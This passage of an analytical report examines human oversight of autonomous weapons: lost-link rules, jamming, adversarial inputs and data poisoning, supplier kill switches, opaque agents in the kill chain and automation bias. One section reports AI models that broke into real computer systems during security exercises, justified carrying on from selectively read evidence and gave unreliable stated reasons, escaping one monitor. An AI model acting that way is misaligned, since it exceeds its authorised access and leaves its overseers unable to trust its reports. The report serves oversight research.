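| None | Nothing | There is no connection to lose |

A crew beside the weapon has the most dependable control, but American policy now relies on it less. Scharre explains that under the 2012 directive, supervised defensive weapons were exempt from senior review only if people were located with them and could shut them down by hand if they malfunctioned. The 2023 version removed that condition. The Department of Defense can now put a system such as Aegis on an uncrewed ship without senior review, as long as an operator supervises it. That operator may be far away and depend entirely on the communications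 network.

### What a weapon must do when the link fails

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive included a rule on lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles and aircraft. If communications failed or became degraded, the weapon was not to select and engage any target that an authorised person had not already selected. For example, if an operator had chosen three trucks before jamming cut the link, the drone could still attack those three, but not a fourth that drove into view.

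The 2023 text omits this rule, though much of it follows from the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which has no exception for a broken link. A drone designed to choose the fourth truck by itself would be an autonomous weapon, which generally needs the senior review. Even under the old rule, senior officials could approve a weapon that didn't comply. The main loss is that designers are no longer explicitly told to plan for a broken link.

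The directive's limits on time and area still apply when the link fails. A jammed drone that drifts out of its area can't get more input from an operator, so it must abort the attack.

The Department has good reason to restore the explicit rule when it updates the directive. If a drone starts choosing its own targets whenever it loses contact, anyone who jams its signal can end human supervision. Troops who jam a drone to protect a town could leave it choosing targets unsupervised directly above that town.

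### Jamming and onboard autonomy in Ukraine

Jamming in the war in Ukraine has given designers a strong reason to move functions from the operator to the drone. The analyst Kateryna Bondar reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%, because the drones no longer needed constant manual control or a stable connection. These figures are estimates from people involved in the war, not results from a controlled trial, but an army would find it hard to turn down even a much smaller improvement.

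A drone can be made more autonomous while a person still chooses the target. It can navigate without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored images. It can also lock on to a truck that an operator has picked out and follow it for the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often worst and hills or buildings block the signal.

If the link fails before the operator has seen a target, the drone has to abandon the mission or find a target by itself. The Russian V2U can reportedly find its own targets. An army whose drones mostly lose their links early in flight has a strong incentive to allow this, because otherwise it wastes most of them.

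Some designers have gone further and built drones without the link, such as the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia and the Ukrainian ones near Bakhmut. Jamming may have influenced both designs, but a drone that sends no signals is also harder to detect, and a crew that doesn't have to steer can launch more drones at once. Commercial interests matter too, since defence companies are rushing to add AI to their products, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes. Better protection against jamming might therefore not persuade armed forces to return the choice of target to people.

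### Interference with the model

A drone that depends less on its communications link depends more on its model, which an enemy can also interfere with. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists adversarial inputs and data poisoning among the ways to exploit an opponent's reliance on autonomy. Adversarial inputs are objects or signals that an enemy arranges to make the model mislabel what its sensor picks up, without changing the model itself. Data poisoning corrupts the examples the model learns from, so the weapon already has the fault when the armed force receives it. Someone with access to the finished model could also alter its weights.

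An operator has the best chance of noticing an adversarial input, because people and classifiers recognise things differently and a picture that misleads the software may not mislead a person. If the software labels a bus as a tank, an operator can notice the mistake and refuse to approve the attack, but only if they look at the video as well as the label. The opposite error is harder to catch. If an enemy makes a tank look like empty ground to the classifier, the operator may receive no alert and have no reason to check the video.

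Poisoning can be much harder to notice because a poisoned model may work normally until a particular feature appears in its input. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a small, nearly constant number of corrupted documents could plant such a hidden behaviour in language models of very different sizes. The larger models were trained on far more clean text, but this did not protect them. The researchers tested language models and a fairly harmless behaviour, so the result may not carry over to a drone's image classifier, but it suggests that an armed force shouldn't rely on the quantity of its training data for protection.

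Even when interference causes visible errors, an operator may mistake them for ordinary ones. Suppose a classifier normally mislabels 2% of tractors, and poisoning doubles this to 4%. Over 100 tractors, a sound classifier would make two errors on average and a poisoned one four. But a sound classifier would make four or more errors about 14% of the time by chance, so four errors would be weak evidence of tampering. Over 1,000 tractors, the averages would be 20 and 40, and a sound classifier would almost never make 40 or more errors.

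One crew is unlikely to see that many encounters, but an office that collects reports from every crew might. The monitoring the directive requires after fielding could therefore detect some interference that no individual operator could. It would work only if crews reported errors and someone checked what the drones had attacked, which is difficult when they fly without a link. It would also miss hidden behaviour that an enemy saved for one important day.

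No public experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether weapon operators notice a poisoned or deceived classifier, and nobody seems to have measured how often they would miss one. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues more generally that time pressure and automation bias turn supervision into rubber-stamping, which would make operators less likely to notice.

Software that recommends targets needs protection too, because an intruder who reorders a target list could influence many attacks at once. The directive's anti-tamper rules appear not to cover this software unless it is part of a weapon system. CSIS has proposed treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. If the Department adopted that definition, the directive's security requirements could apply to the targeting software as well as to the drone.

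### Changes by suppliers

A supplier may be able to alter or disable a model without breaking into anything, because it made the model and may still maintain it. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, requires agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability" to disable, degrade or materially modify, without the government's approval, a system that forces depend on.

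The word "capability" makes this rule demanding. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* summarises it as a duty to use contract clauses, though the memorandum also allows "other means". A contract can penalise a company for switching off a model, but the company may still be able to do it, and a contract does not bind an enemy. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the rule as a ban on "kill switches", with loss of the contract as the final sanction.

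To remove the capability itself, the government would probably have to run its own copy of a model on its own computers and control every update. It has taken a step in that direction. In May 2026 the Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. A drone that runs its model on an onboard chip and has no communications link is already out of its supplier's reach after launch, so the rule matters mainly when somebody installs or updates its software on the ground.

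The rule helps operators because a crew learns how a drone behaves partly by using it, and a supplier who quietly changed the model could make that experience misleading. The rule also prevents a company from withdrawing its model halfway through a mission.

However, a company may have good reason to intervene, for example if it discovers that its model mistakes ambulances for trucks or that an intruder has altered the weights. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* points out that a company can no longer withdraw a deployed model on its own. It can warn the government and ask for approval to fix the fault, but the memorandum sets no deadline for an answer. The White House defined "AI incident response" to include recovery from adversarial attacks, but no instruction in the public text uses the term. The classified annex may contain more detail, as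 may a strategy on baseline AI security practices that was due by 3 October.

Gallego also questioned whether the government could adopt AI quickly and still analyse the risks properly. He cited the memorandum's instructions to remove unnecessary barriers to deployment and to adapt commercial or open-source AI. Once the government has its own copy of an open-source model, the original developer can't switch it off. But officials may know little about the data used to train it, and somebody could have poisoned the model before the government obtained it.

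NSPM-11 also requires approval from the government, not the operator. An office in Washington could approve a new version of a classifier that makes different mistakes from the old one. The directive requires the services to review their training periodically, and a substantial change would need a new senior review. But neither document specifically requires anyone to tell the crew about each update before their next launch.

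## Whether operators can understand what the weapon will do

Even a crew that hears about every software update may not know what the updated weapon will do. Supporters and critics of human oversight agree that operators should understand their weapons, but they often mean different things by "understand".

### Four meanings of "understanding"

**Knowing the mechanism** means knowing how a weapon gets from sensor data to an attack. A Harpy crew can know this, because the rule is a list of radio frequencies. Probably nobody knows it for a drone with a large neural network. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give two reasons. A system is opaque in practice if an expert could in theory trace its calculations but there are too many weights to examine, or if engineers retrain it before anyone can finish reviewing it.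 It is opaque in principle if no one, including its developers, is in a position to understand it. Wood and Rebera think nearly every system trained on a large dataset is opaque in both ways.

**Predicting behaviour** means knowing what the weapon is likely to do in a given place. People can often do this without knowing how the weapon works, as a commander can after watching enough test flights of a drone. An engineer who reads through the drone's weights may still have no idea what it will attack.

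**Knowing the failure conditions** means knowing when the predictions stop being reliable. Operators can miss these conditions if they see only an average. Suppose a drone makes 1,000 identifications in tests, 900 over desert and 100 over farmland. It gets 9 wrong over desert and 31 wrong over farmland, so its overall accuracy is 96%. A crew about to launch it over farmland needs to know that its accuracy there was only 69%.

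Testing does not cover every condition in which a weapon might fail. An article in Just Security argues that users of military AI must be able to gauge how much they don't know. An infrared satellite, for example, does not record an object's colour, which matters if colour distinguishes a civilian vehicle from a military one. The article also raises the question of how many pictures of children holding sticks were in the training data. If there were none, nobody can say with much confidence whether the system would mistake a stick for a rifle.

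**Knowing the reason for a particular choice** means knowing why the weapon picked this truck and not the one behind it. An operator can't learn that from a score of 0.67 for "tank", because the score doesn't show what in the picture produced it.

The kind of understanding an operator needs depends on when they decide. Someone who launches a fire-and-forget weapon never sees which target it selects, so they need to predict its behaviour and know the conditions in which it fails. Someone who approves each strike can also use an explanation of why the weapon selected a target, because they can compare it with the picture on the screen.

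### What American policy asks people to understand

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to have an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators", so that operators can make informed decisions about targets. For example, the interface could clearly show which actions the operators need to perform and which the system will perform. It must also give "transparent feedback" on the system's status. The earlier version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), required "traceable feedback" instead and didn't include the example.

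A fairly simple screen could satisfy this clause. It might show "searching", then "target found", then "attacking in ten seconds", beside a button that stops the attack. The operator would know what the weapon was about to do, but not why it had chosen that target or how often it chose the wrong target over farmland. The directive separately requires training, in which operators are supposed to learn about the weapon's limits.

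Another clause deals more directly with how the weapon works, requiring its technology and data to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". In a commentary for CNAS (2023), Scharre notes that this wording was new in 2023 and links it to the spread of deep neural networks, which often lack transparency. But "relevant personnel" could mean engineers and auditors, not the crew. The clause also requires people to be able to explain the technology, but does not require the weapon to display a reason for each choice.

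The new wording follows the Department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020. The "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". It also calls for auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Again, the words "relevant" and "appropriate" leave the Department to decide who must understand what.

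| Meaning | What someone would know about a drone with a trained classifier | Closest American requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Which features of a picture raise the score for "truck" | Appropriate understanding by relevant personnel |
| Behaviour | What the drone will probably attack in an area like this one | An understandable interface, realistic tests and training |
| Failure conditions | That the drone often mistakes tractors for trucks | Training in what the weapon can and cannot do |
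| Reason for a choice | Why the drone picked this vehicle | No explicit duty to tell the operator before an attack |

The ethical principles probably still apply to weapons, because the Department of Defense made them binding through its 2023 directive, which no published version has replaced. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog was also still comparing projects with the Department's guidelines for responsible AI. But the update that President Trump ordered could drop or weaken the principles, and the Department has not publicly confirmed that it will keep them.

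### Maoz's argument

Uri Maoz, who studies how intentions lead to actions, thinks that rules of this kind assume far more understanding than people have. He set out his case in MIT Technology Review on 16 April 2026. As Maoz (2026), in *Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War*, presents it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who oversees an AI system can prevent a wrongful attack only if they know what the system is trying to do.
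2. Advanced AI systems are opaque. People can see the inputs and outputs, but even the developers cannot fully interpret what happens in between.
3. The reasons a system gives for its output are not always trustworthy, so asking it doesn't solve the problem.
4. An operator can therefore approve an attack while being wrong about what the system is pursuing.
5. Keeping a human in the loop is therefore not a reliable safeguard.

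Maoz calls the difference between what a system is pursuing and what its operator believes it is pursuing the "intention gap".

In his example, an AI system plans an attack on an enemy munitions factory. It recommends hitting a building full of munitions and reports a 92% chance of success, because the munitions will explode and destroy the site. An operator sees a legitimate target and a high chance of success, and approves the strike. The operator doesn't know that the calculation included damage to a nearby children's hospital, which would draw emergency crews away while the factory burned down.

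If Maoz is right, the problem is serious even by the American standard, which puts most weight on whether machines carry out the intentions of their commanders and operators. This operator intended to destroy a factory, not to use injured children to keep the fire engines away.

### Whether the example needs an opaque system

The same thing could happen with software that anyone can read. Suppose a programmer writes a twenty-line planner that scores each possible strike by its chance of closing the factory for a month. A strike on the assembly hall scores 0.75, because firefighters would probably save part of the building. A strike on the munitions store scores 0.92, because the firefighters would be at the hospital. The planner recommends striking the store and displays "92%".

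Now suppose the programmer subtracts 0.01 from the score for each civilian casualty the planner predicts. If it predicts 2 casualties from the strike on the hall and 40 from the strike on the store, the scores become 0.73 and 0.52, and the planner recommends the hall. The original objective ignored civilians, and the display made this fault worse by showing only the chance of success. A second line reading "expected civilian casualties: 40" would have alerted any attentive operator, even one who knew nothing about the code.

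The 92% figure may also have been accurate. It covered only whether the factory would close, but the operator took it as a reason to think the whole plan was sound.

So opacity did not cause the wrongful recommendation, but it would make the fault harder to find and correct. A reviewer can read the twenty lines and see that they contain no penalty for harming civilians, but a large neural network has no such lines to check. Even if developers add a penalty during training, they may not know whether the network learned to avoid harming civilians or only to avoid the kinds of harm that appeared in training.

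How well the argument applies also depends on the type of program, and it applies least to a classifier, which sorts pictures and makes no plans. It may still respond to something its designers never intended. If most of the tanks in its training pictures stood in snow, for example, it may have learned to recognise snow. Its operator would then be wrong about what it was detecting, which resembles Maoz's intention gap. But an operator who knew that the classifier made many mistakes in snow would know most of what they needed, without any theory of what it was trying to do.

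The argument fits a planner much better, because a planner compares ways of reaching a goal and can choose one that its operator would have rejected. It fits an agent built on a language model best, because such an agent also has to interpret its instructions and can get the goal wrong as well as the method.

Maoz's argument doesn't depend on the word "intentions", which some critics reject. They object that software has no intentions, and that the word encourages people to look for a mind when they should be measuring errors. The planner in the example has no mind, but its recommendation depends on damage to a hospital, and its operator doesn't know that.

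### Whether a collateral damage estimate would catch it

American forces normally assess a planned strike on a factory in several steps, rather than approving it from a single percentage. Staff first check the area for hospitals, schools and other protected places, many of which are on a no-strike list. They then estimate how far the weapon's blast and fragments would reach and how many civilians could be inside that area. If the expected harm is high, they can choose a smaller weapon or a different time, or refer the decision to a more senior commander.

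This process would probably reveal the hospital, but might not reveal the full danger. A published version of the American method does not account for secondary explosions, because staff cannot predict them consistently. In Maoz's example, the secondary explosions do the damage. If the hospital were outside the range of the bomb itself, the formal estimate could be low. A commander would then have to realise that a building full of munitions might explode, which is not hard to infer, and ask what was nearby.

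The estimate is also useful only if it is independent of the planner. If the same software chooses the target, supplies the map and estimates the casualties, one error can affect all three. Even a separate estimate can be wrong if it relies on wrong data. For example, staff who relied on the wrong label before the strike on the girls' school in Iran would have had little reason to count children in the building.

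Maoz's example is therefore a weak argument against human oversight in general, because ordinary staff work would have a good chance of catching the problem. It is a stronger argument against relying on an operator who sees only the planner's own summary or has too little time to ask for anything else.

### Soldiers, dogs and missiles

Commanders already depend on things whose inner workings they cannot inspect. Nobody can read a soldier's brain, and soldiers sometimes misreport their own motives. Police and soldiers use dogs to find explosives without knowing how the dogs recognise them. A naval officer who authorises a cruise missile launch isn't expected to understand the guidance software, but should know the missile's range, accuracy and common faults.

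On this view, the first premise of Maoz's argument is too strong. People can oversee a system without knowing what it is trying to do if they have measured what it does. If a targeting system harmed fewer civilians than human staff in the same conditions, an army that refused to use it because nobody could explain its calculations might kill more people.

Wood and Rebera develop the comparison with animals. A skilled handler notices small cues that reveal what an animal is doing and is likely to do next. They suggest that operators could "get to know" an AI system in a similar way, by learning what it can do, when it is reliable and how to tell that it is close to its limits. This knowledge combines predicting the system's behaviour with knowing the conditions in which it fails, and requires little or no knowledge of its mechanism.

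But a handler works with the same dog for years, and the dog changes little from month to month. Engineers, by contrast, may retrain a crew's drone between missions. A loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, so its crew can get to know the type, through simulators and earlier flights, but not the individual munition. A drone without a radio link gives its crew no cues after launch. The comparison works best for a system that stays the same and that its operators use often and can watch.

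A second difficulty is that people share expectations that nobody has to spell out. A commander who tells soldiers to put a factory out of action doesn't need to add that they shouldn't burn down a hospital to distract the fire brigade, because any soldier who thought of that plan would know the commander didn't mean it.

Many Western armed forces depend on such shared expectations through "mission command", in which leaders state what they want to achieve and subordinates decide how. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) write in *Meaningful Human Command* that it requires, among other things, mutual trust, a shared understanding of the problem and a clear statement of the commander's intent. They also assess whether machines can satisfy its principles, and for several they answer "Yes and No", depending on the machine's abilities and role.

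Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" in place of "meaningful human control", which they regard as too limiting for capable machines because it assumes that people will manage every detail. Their proposal makes shared understanding more important, since a commander who stops giving detailed instructions has to rely on the machine to fill in what is missing.

Human soldiers don't always behave as their commanders expect either, and some have massacred civilians. But a commander has a lifetime's experience of people and can often guess how a soldier might go wrong, because fear, anger and exhaustion are familiar causes. An AI system may perform well for months and then fail in a way that no person would, such as treating a hospital as a useful way to cause delay.

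Missiles and dogs don't share a commander's expectations, but they can do few things that would surprise anyone. A missile cannot invent a plan, and a dog usually works within sight of its handler. The comparison therefore supports using weapons like the Harpy, and using simple drones in well-chosen areas. It gives much less support to using a system that can choose among many kinds of action, because tests can cover only a small share of what such a system might do.

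### Judgement as a limited resource

Wood and Rebera accept that operators will not understand the mechanism of many AI systems, and ask how a responsible commander should decide whether to use one. Their answer relies on practical judgement, the ability to notice what matters in a situation without applying a rule. They give the example of soldiers who may legally attack an enemy but hesitate when they find him bathing or enjoying the sunshine. A system that only identifies enemy soldiers would treat him as a valid target whatever he was doing.

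They argue that machines cannot have this kind of judgement because it cannot be written down as rules. That doesn't follow, because a network can learn to recognise a truck from examples, even though nobody can write down a rule for that either. A system might learn to recognise a bathing soldier in the same way. It is much less certain that the system would treat him the way a person should, and an army would need evidence of that before relying on it.

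Wood and Rebera's more original idea is that judgement is a resource that runs out. A tired or overloaded commander makes worse decisions and needs rest or fewer decisions to make. They therefore recommend that commanders avoid opaque systems unless two conditions are both met: doing without one would exhaust the judgement needed for other important decisions, and simpler systems and other people cannot take over enough of the work.

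They imagine a commander watching an enemy mobilise aircraft and ground forces. She can handle the present threats, but not a second front or sabotage behind her lines as well. She could let an opaque system analyse surveillance data, or let one launch interceptors when fixed conditions are met. She could also hand over the whole targeting process, but only for incoming missiles and drones. Each option leaves her more attention for decisions that affect people more directly.

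A commander also should not use a system without understanding roughly how it works, what mistakes it might make and how serious they could be. A commander with only partial knowledge should compensate with tighter limits on time and area and more cautious settings. If a subordinate lacks the necessary judgement, a superior should take the decision away from them.

Wood and Rebera's standard is useful because it connects what a person knows to what they may do. It requires the person making the decision to have some understanding of the weapon, which makes it stricter than the wording the expert group in Geneva adopted in September. That wording requires only that a weapon's capabilities and limits "can be understood".

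Wood and Rebera's approach has a weakness, because it relies on commanders to assess themselves accurately when they are under the most strain. They suggest that a commander who delegated tasks to an opaque system should end the day with almost no capacity for judgement left, since otherwise the delegation was unnecessary. But a commander with none left cannot respond to a surprise attack that evening, and exhausted people are often poor judges of how exhausted they are. An armed force could reduce this risk by setting limits on working hours and minimum training requirements in advance. Wood and Rebera accept that rules and technical measures are also needed, and present judgement as one of several protections.

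### Agents that decide what people see

All of this assumes that a person can still judge the important questions. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that AI agents could remove those questions from human judgement before anyone notices. Such an agent uses a language model to interpret an instruction, divide it into steps, carry them out with other software or sensors, check the results and repeat until it reaches its goal.

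Davidovic is mainly concerned with agents that combine battlefield data and help manage operations. Anduril's Lattice software already merges information from thousands of sensors and devices into a single picture for commanders, although there is no public evidence that a language model runs it. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon promised to develop agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, its Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language.

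Agents are attractive because a commander could give them new goals in the middle of an operation, while older software needs its goals programmed in advance. For example, a commander could tell an agent that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and ask it to find out which. The agent might match a patch of blue recorded by three cameras to the hostage's clothes.

Davidovic identifies four features that make agents useful, and argues that each one moves decisions from people to the software:

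- **Initiative.** An agent can decide when to send another drone for a closer look and when to consult a person. If it has stored a case in which shade from trees changed a vehicle's apparent colour, it may accept a lower level of confidence the next time.
- **Interpretation.** An agent can reconcile a video of four vehicles with a patrol's report of "a small convoy" and an intercepted request for fuel. The operator may see only the conclusion.
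- **Goal-directed behaviour.** Given an order to maintain air superiority over a sector, an agent can set its own smaller goals and reorder them as the situation changes. The commander's intention passes through many steps that the commander never saw.
- **Memory.** An agent may respond differently to two situations that look the same to an operator, because it has stored something from an earlier battle. The operator cannot easily tell whether the agent has better information or has made a mistake.

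Davidovic then proposes that human judgement must, at a minimum, be a meaningful part of the explanation for why an attack happened. A person who merely approves a target may fail this test. Davidovic compares them to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer left out video evidence of an alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's omission is the main explanation for the mistake.

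This argument is stronger than Maoz's example because it doesn't require a strange plan. Even if every item an operator sees is true, the operator could still approve the wrong target because the agent left out one report. A clear interface wouldn't help, since it would show only what the agent included.

However, commanders have always depended on staff to select information for them, and most generals have still exercised judgement, so selection alone does not make the final decision meaningless. Human staff differ from agents in that a commander can question them, knows roughly how they were trained and can hold them responsible for leaving something out. The prosecutor could also have asked for the complete file. Whether an operator's approval means anything therefore depends partly on whether they can get information the agent did not choose and have time to read it.

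Davidovic argues that people could not supervise the agent while it works because there would be too many steps for anyone to follow. They would need another AI system to monitor the agent, and would then be judging whether the monitor worked rather than whether a target was legitimate. This is probably true of checking every step, but an analyst could still examine a random sample of targets in full and look for evidence the agent had left out. That would at least show how often the agent left evidence out.

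Engineers could also prevent an agent from making some decisions. Ordinary code could block any target below a fixed level of confidence until a person had reviewed it, regardless of what the agent had stored about trees and shade. Davidovic recommends including parts that no language model interprets, along with new methods of testing. A ban on using agents for these tasks is unrealistic, in Davidovic's view, and a nominal human role may distract governments from measures that would work better.

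The argument applies to some weapons more than others. Davidovic accepts that people can reduce the safety risks of object-recognition software on a one-way attack drone. An operator can see direct evidence about the target in the drone's video, whereas an agent's summary includes only what the agent selected.

Annett and Giordano (2026), of the US National Defense University, warn in *Losing the Loop* that commanders may judge the results of a strike with the same data systems that recommended it. Suppose an agent wrongly identifies a warehouse as a barracks. After the strike, it compares pictures, finds rubble and records a destroyed barracks. The record makes its method look reliable, and it may use the same method again. Annett and Giordano call for continuous checks against conditions on the ground, but recognise that armed forces in a hurry will be tempted to skip them.

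Their essay and Davidovic's paper are arguments about what could happen. Neither measures how often agents omit important evidence or how often officers notice the omissions. Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents.

### Agents that entered real systems during tests

Some evidence about capable AI agents comes from outside the military. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) examines four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

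Anthropic concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misaligned behaviour. They interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on, and they kept working on the task even when this could cause real harm. The company had checked its models before release but found no sign of behaviour this serious.

In the most worrying case, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. To test how much this mattered, researchers reran the model from points in the record, changing the evidence to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved in much the same way, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its written reasons were therefore a poor guide to what would change its behaviour, which supports the third premise of Maoz's argument.

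The assessment also shows that a single good result can be misleading. Another model stopped its attack once it recognised that its surroundings were real, but when researchers reran it from earlier points in the record, it continued the attack in most of the runs.

A second AI system might not have caught the worst case either. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and it would have missed this incident because it relied on the model's description of its surroundings as simulated. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably.

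Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to conceal what they did. The models and their operators differed over what was acceptable in pursuit of an agreed goal, as in the example of the munitions store. The testers share some of the blame, because they had told the models something false about the internet connection and the instructions didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

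These results can't provide an error rate for weapons, because the exercises called for attacks on computers and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. Behaviour also varied between models. In a simulated version of the worst incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. An operator who knew the older model would have expected the newer ones to act harmfully more often than they did.

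The incidents show how hard it can be to find out why a model made a particular choice. In its first report, on 30 July, Anthropic suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. Six weeks later it withdrew that explanation for the most serious case and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. Anthropic had built the models, kept complete records and could rerun them as often as it liked. An operator deciding whether to approve a strike might have only the agent's stated reason and a few minutes to consider it.

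## How people perform when they supervise automated weapons

A person can understand a weapon well and still supervise it badly. An air defence operator may know that the system sometimes mistakes friendly aircraft for missiles, yet accept its label when it makes this mistake. More training in how the system works might not prevent this, because the operator already has the knowledge but fails to use it.

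### Automation bias, vigilance and skill

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine despite evidence against it. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice, for example by approving an attack on a tractor that the software labelled a truck. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the machine gave no warning, for example by overlooking an ambulance that the software did not mark. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

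In a classic experiment on vigilance, published in 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report whenever it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Supervising a reliable weapon is a similar task, because its mistakes are rare and hard to distinguish from normal operation. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) conclude that operators review the work of AI agents less critically once the agents prove useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. They base this on interviews and earlier literature, not an experiment.

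People who rely on automation can also lose skill over time. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may explain part of the fall. But the same could happen to a crew that lets software identify aircraft for years and then has to check its identifications during an attack.

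These problems need different remedies from ignorance. An operator who doesn't know that a classifier confuses tractors with trucks needs information, but one who knows and has stopped checking may need a shorter shift, more practice or a rule that requires a second check. Improving the machine may make supervision harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

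### When review makes the results worse

Suppose a machine makes yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a vehicle is military, and is right with probability *p*. A person reviews every answer, catching each error with probability *c* and overriding each correct answer with probability *r*.

The final answer is right in two situations. Either the machine was right and the person left the answer alone, which has probability *p*(1 − *r*), or the machine was wrong and the person caught the error, which has probability (1 − *p*)*c*. Without review, the probability of a right answer is simply *p*. Subtracting this from the total gives the effect of the review:

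change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*c* − *pr*

A supervisor who rarely overrides a machine's correct answers can still reduce accuracy, because the machine may give far more correct answers than wrong ones. For example, a machine that is right 90% of the time makes 100 errors in 1,000 judgements. If its supervisor corrects half of those errors but also overrides 6% of the 900 correct answers, they fix 50 answers and spoil 54, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.6%.

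Human review improves accuracy only if *c*/*r* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the machine is right, *c* is the probability that the person overrides a wrong answer, and *r* is the probability that the person overrides a right one. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the person must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. If it is right 99% of the time, the person must be more than 99 times as likely.

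However, accuracy counts all errors equally, and in war some are usually worse than others. If all 1,000 answers were recommendations to attack, the review would prevent 50 wrongful attacks but also 54 legitimate ones. Many commanders would accept that trade-off, even though accuracy fell. A ship's captain might not, if each missed target were a missile heading for the ship. The trade-off also looks much worse if the person can override a recommendation to hold fire, because some mistaken overrides are then attacks that the machine would not have made.

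Operators who are told to be more suspicious will probably reject more right answers along with the wrong ones. To raise *c* without raising *r*, they need something that helps them tell right answers from wrong ones, such as a recent picture from a different sensor, or a list of known errors to compare with conditions in the target area. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about a machine's output and verify it independently. For example, an interface could ask operators to identify a vehicle before it shows them the software's answer. Trainers could also plant errors in exercises and afterwards show crews the errors they missed and the correct answers they rejected.

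Another approach is to review fewer answers. Suppose the software marks 200 of its 1,000 answers as doubtful, and these contain 80 of its 100 errors. A person with the same *c* and *r* who reviews only those 200 will correct 40 errors and spoil about 7 right answers, raising accuracy to about 93.3%. This works only if the software can identify its doubtful answers, and the 20 errors it did not mark will all get through.

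### Experiments on identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to advice when identifying aircraft. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Participants had five practice rounds with feedback and then ten test rounds, each with 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, offered an opinion, and participants could keep their answer or switch. The opinion was wrong in half of the experimental conditions that included advice.

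People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Among participants advised by an algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by a technology but not enough to recognise its limits. Participants who got every practice round wrong also switched more often after advice from the algorithm (more than 25% of the time) than those who got every round right (18%).

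These differences are fairly small, and switching is not always a mistake, because people also switch when the advice is correct. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, slightly above the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to advice. An armed force would not knowingly field an aid that was wrong half the time. If operators trust reliable machines more, as Lyell and Coiera found, the experiment may understate automation bias in the field.

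In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same test to 236 of the 529 cadets they had invited at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with 702 participants in the earlier experiment who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets switched 6.5% of the time and the civilians 11.6%. The paper's summary statistics give higher rates, 14% and 23%, but a similar ratio. The cadets hardly distinguished between human and AI advice. They responded more to how well the adviser had been tested, switching 8.5% of the time when it had "undergone extensive testing and training" and 4.6% when the testing was unfinished. The civilians switched about equally often in both cases.

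Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by eye. The civilians followed wrong advice from the AI in 9% of trials. The cadets were less than half as likely to do so, according to Defense One (2026).

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may protect officers from automation bias, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they needed advice less. If that explains much of the difference, armed forces should worry about loss of skill, since crews who can no longer do the task themselves would behave more like the civilians. The comparison has other weaknesses. The civilians took the test three years earlier, the cadets volunteered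 for a small amount of course credit, and cadets are not yet officers responsible for real attacks.

### An experiment with Israeli military personnel

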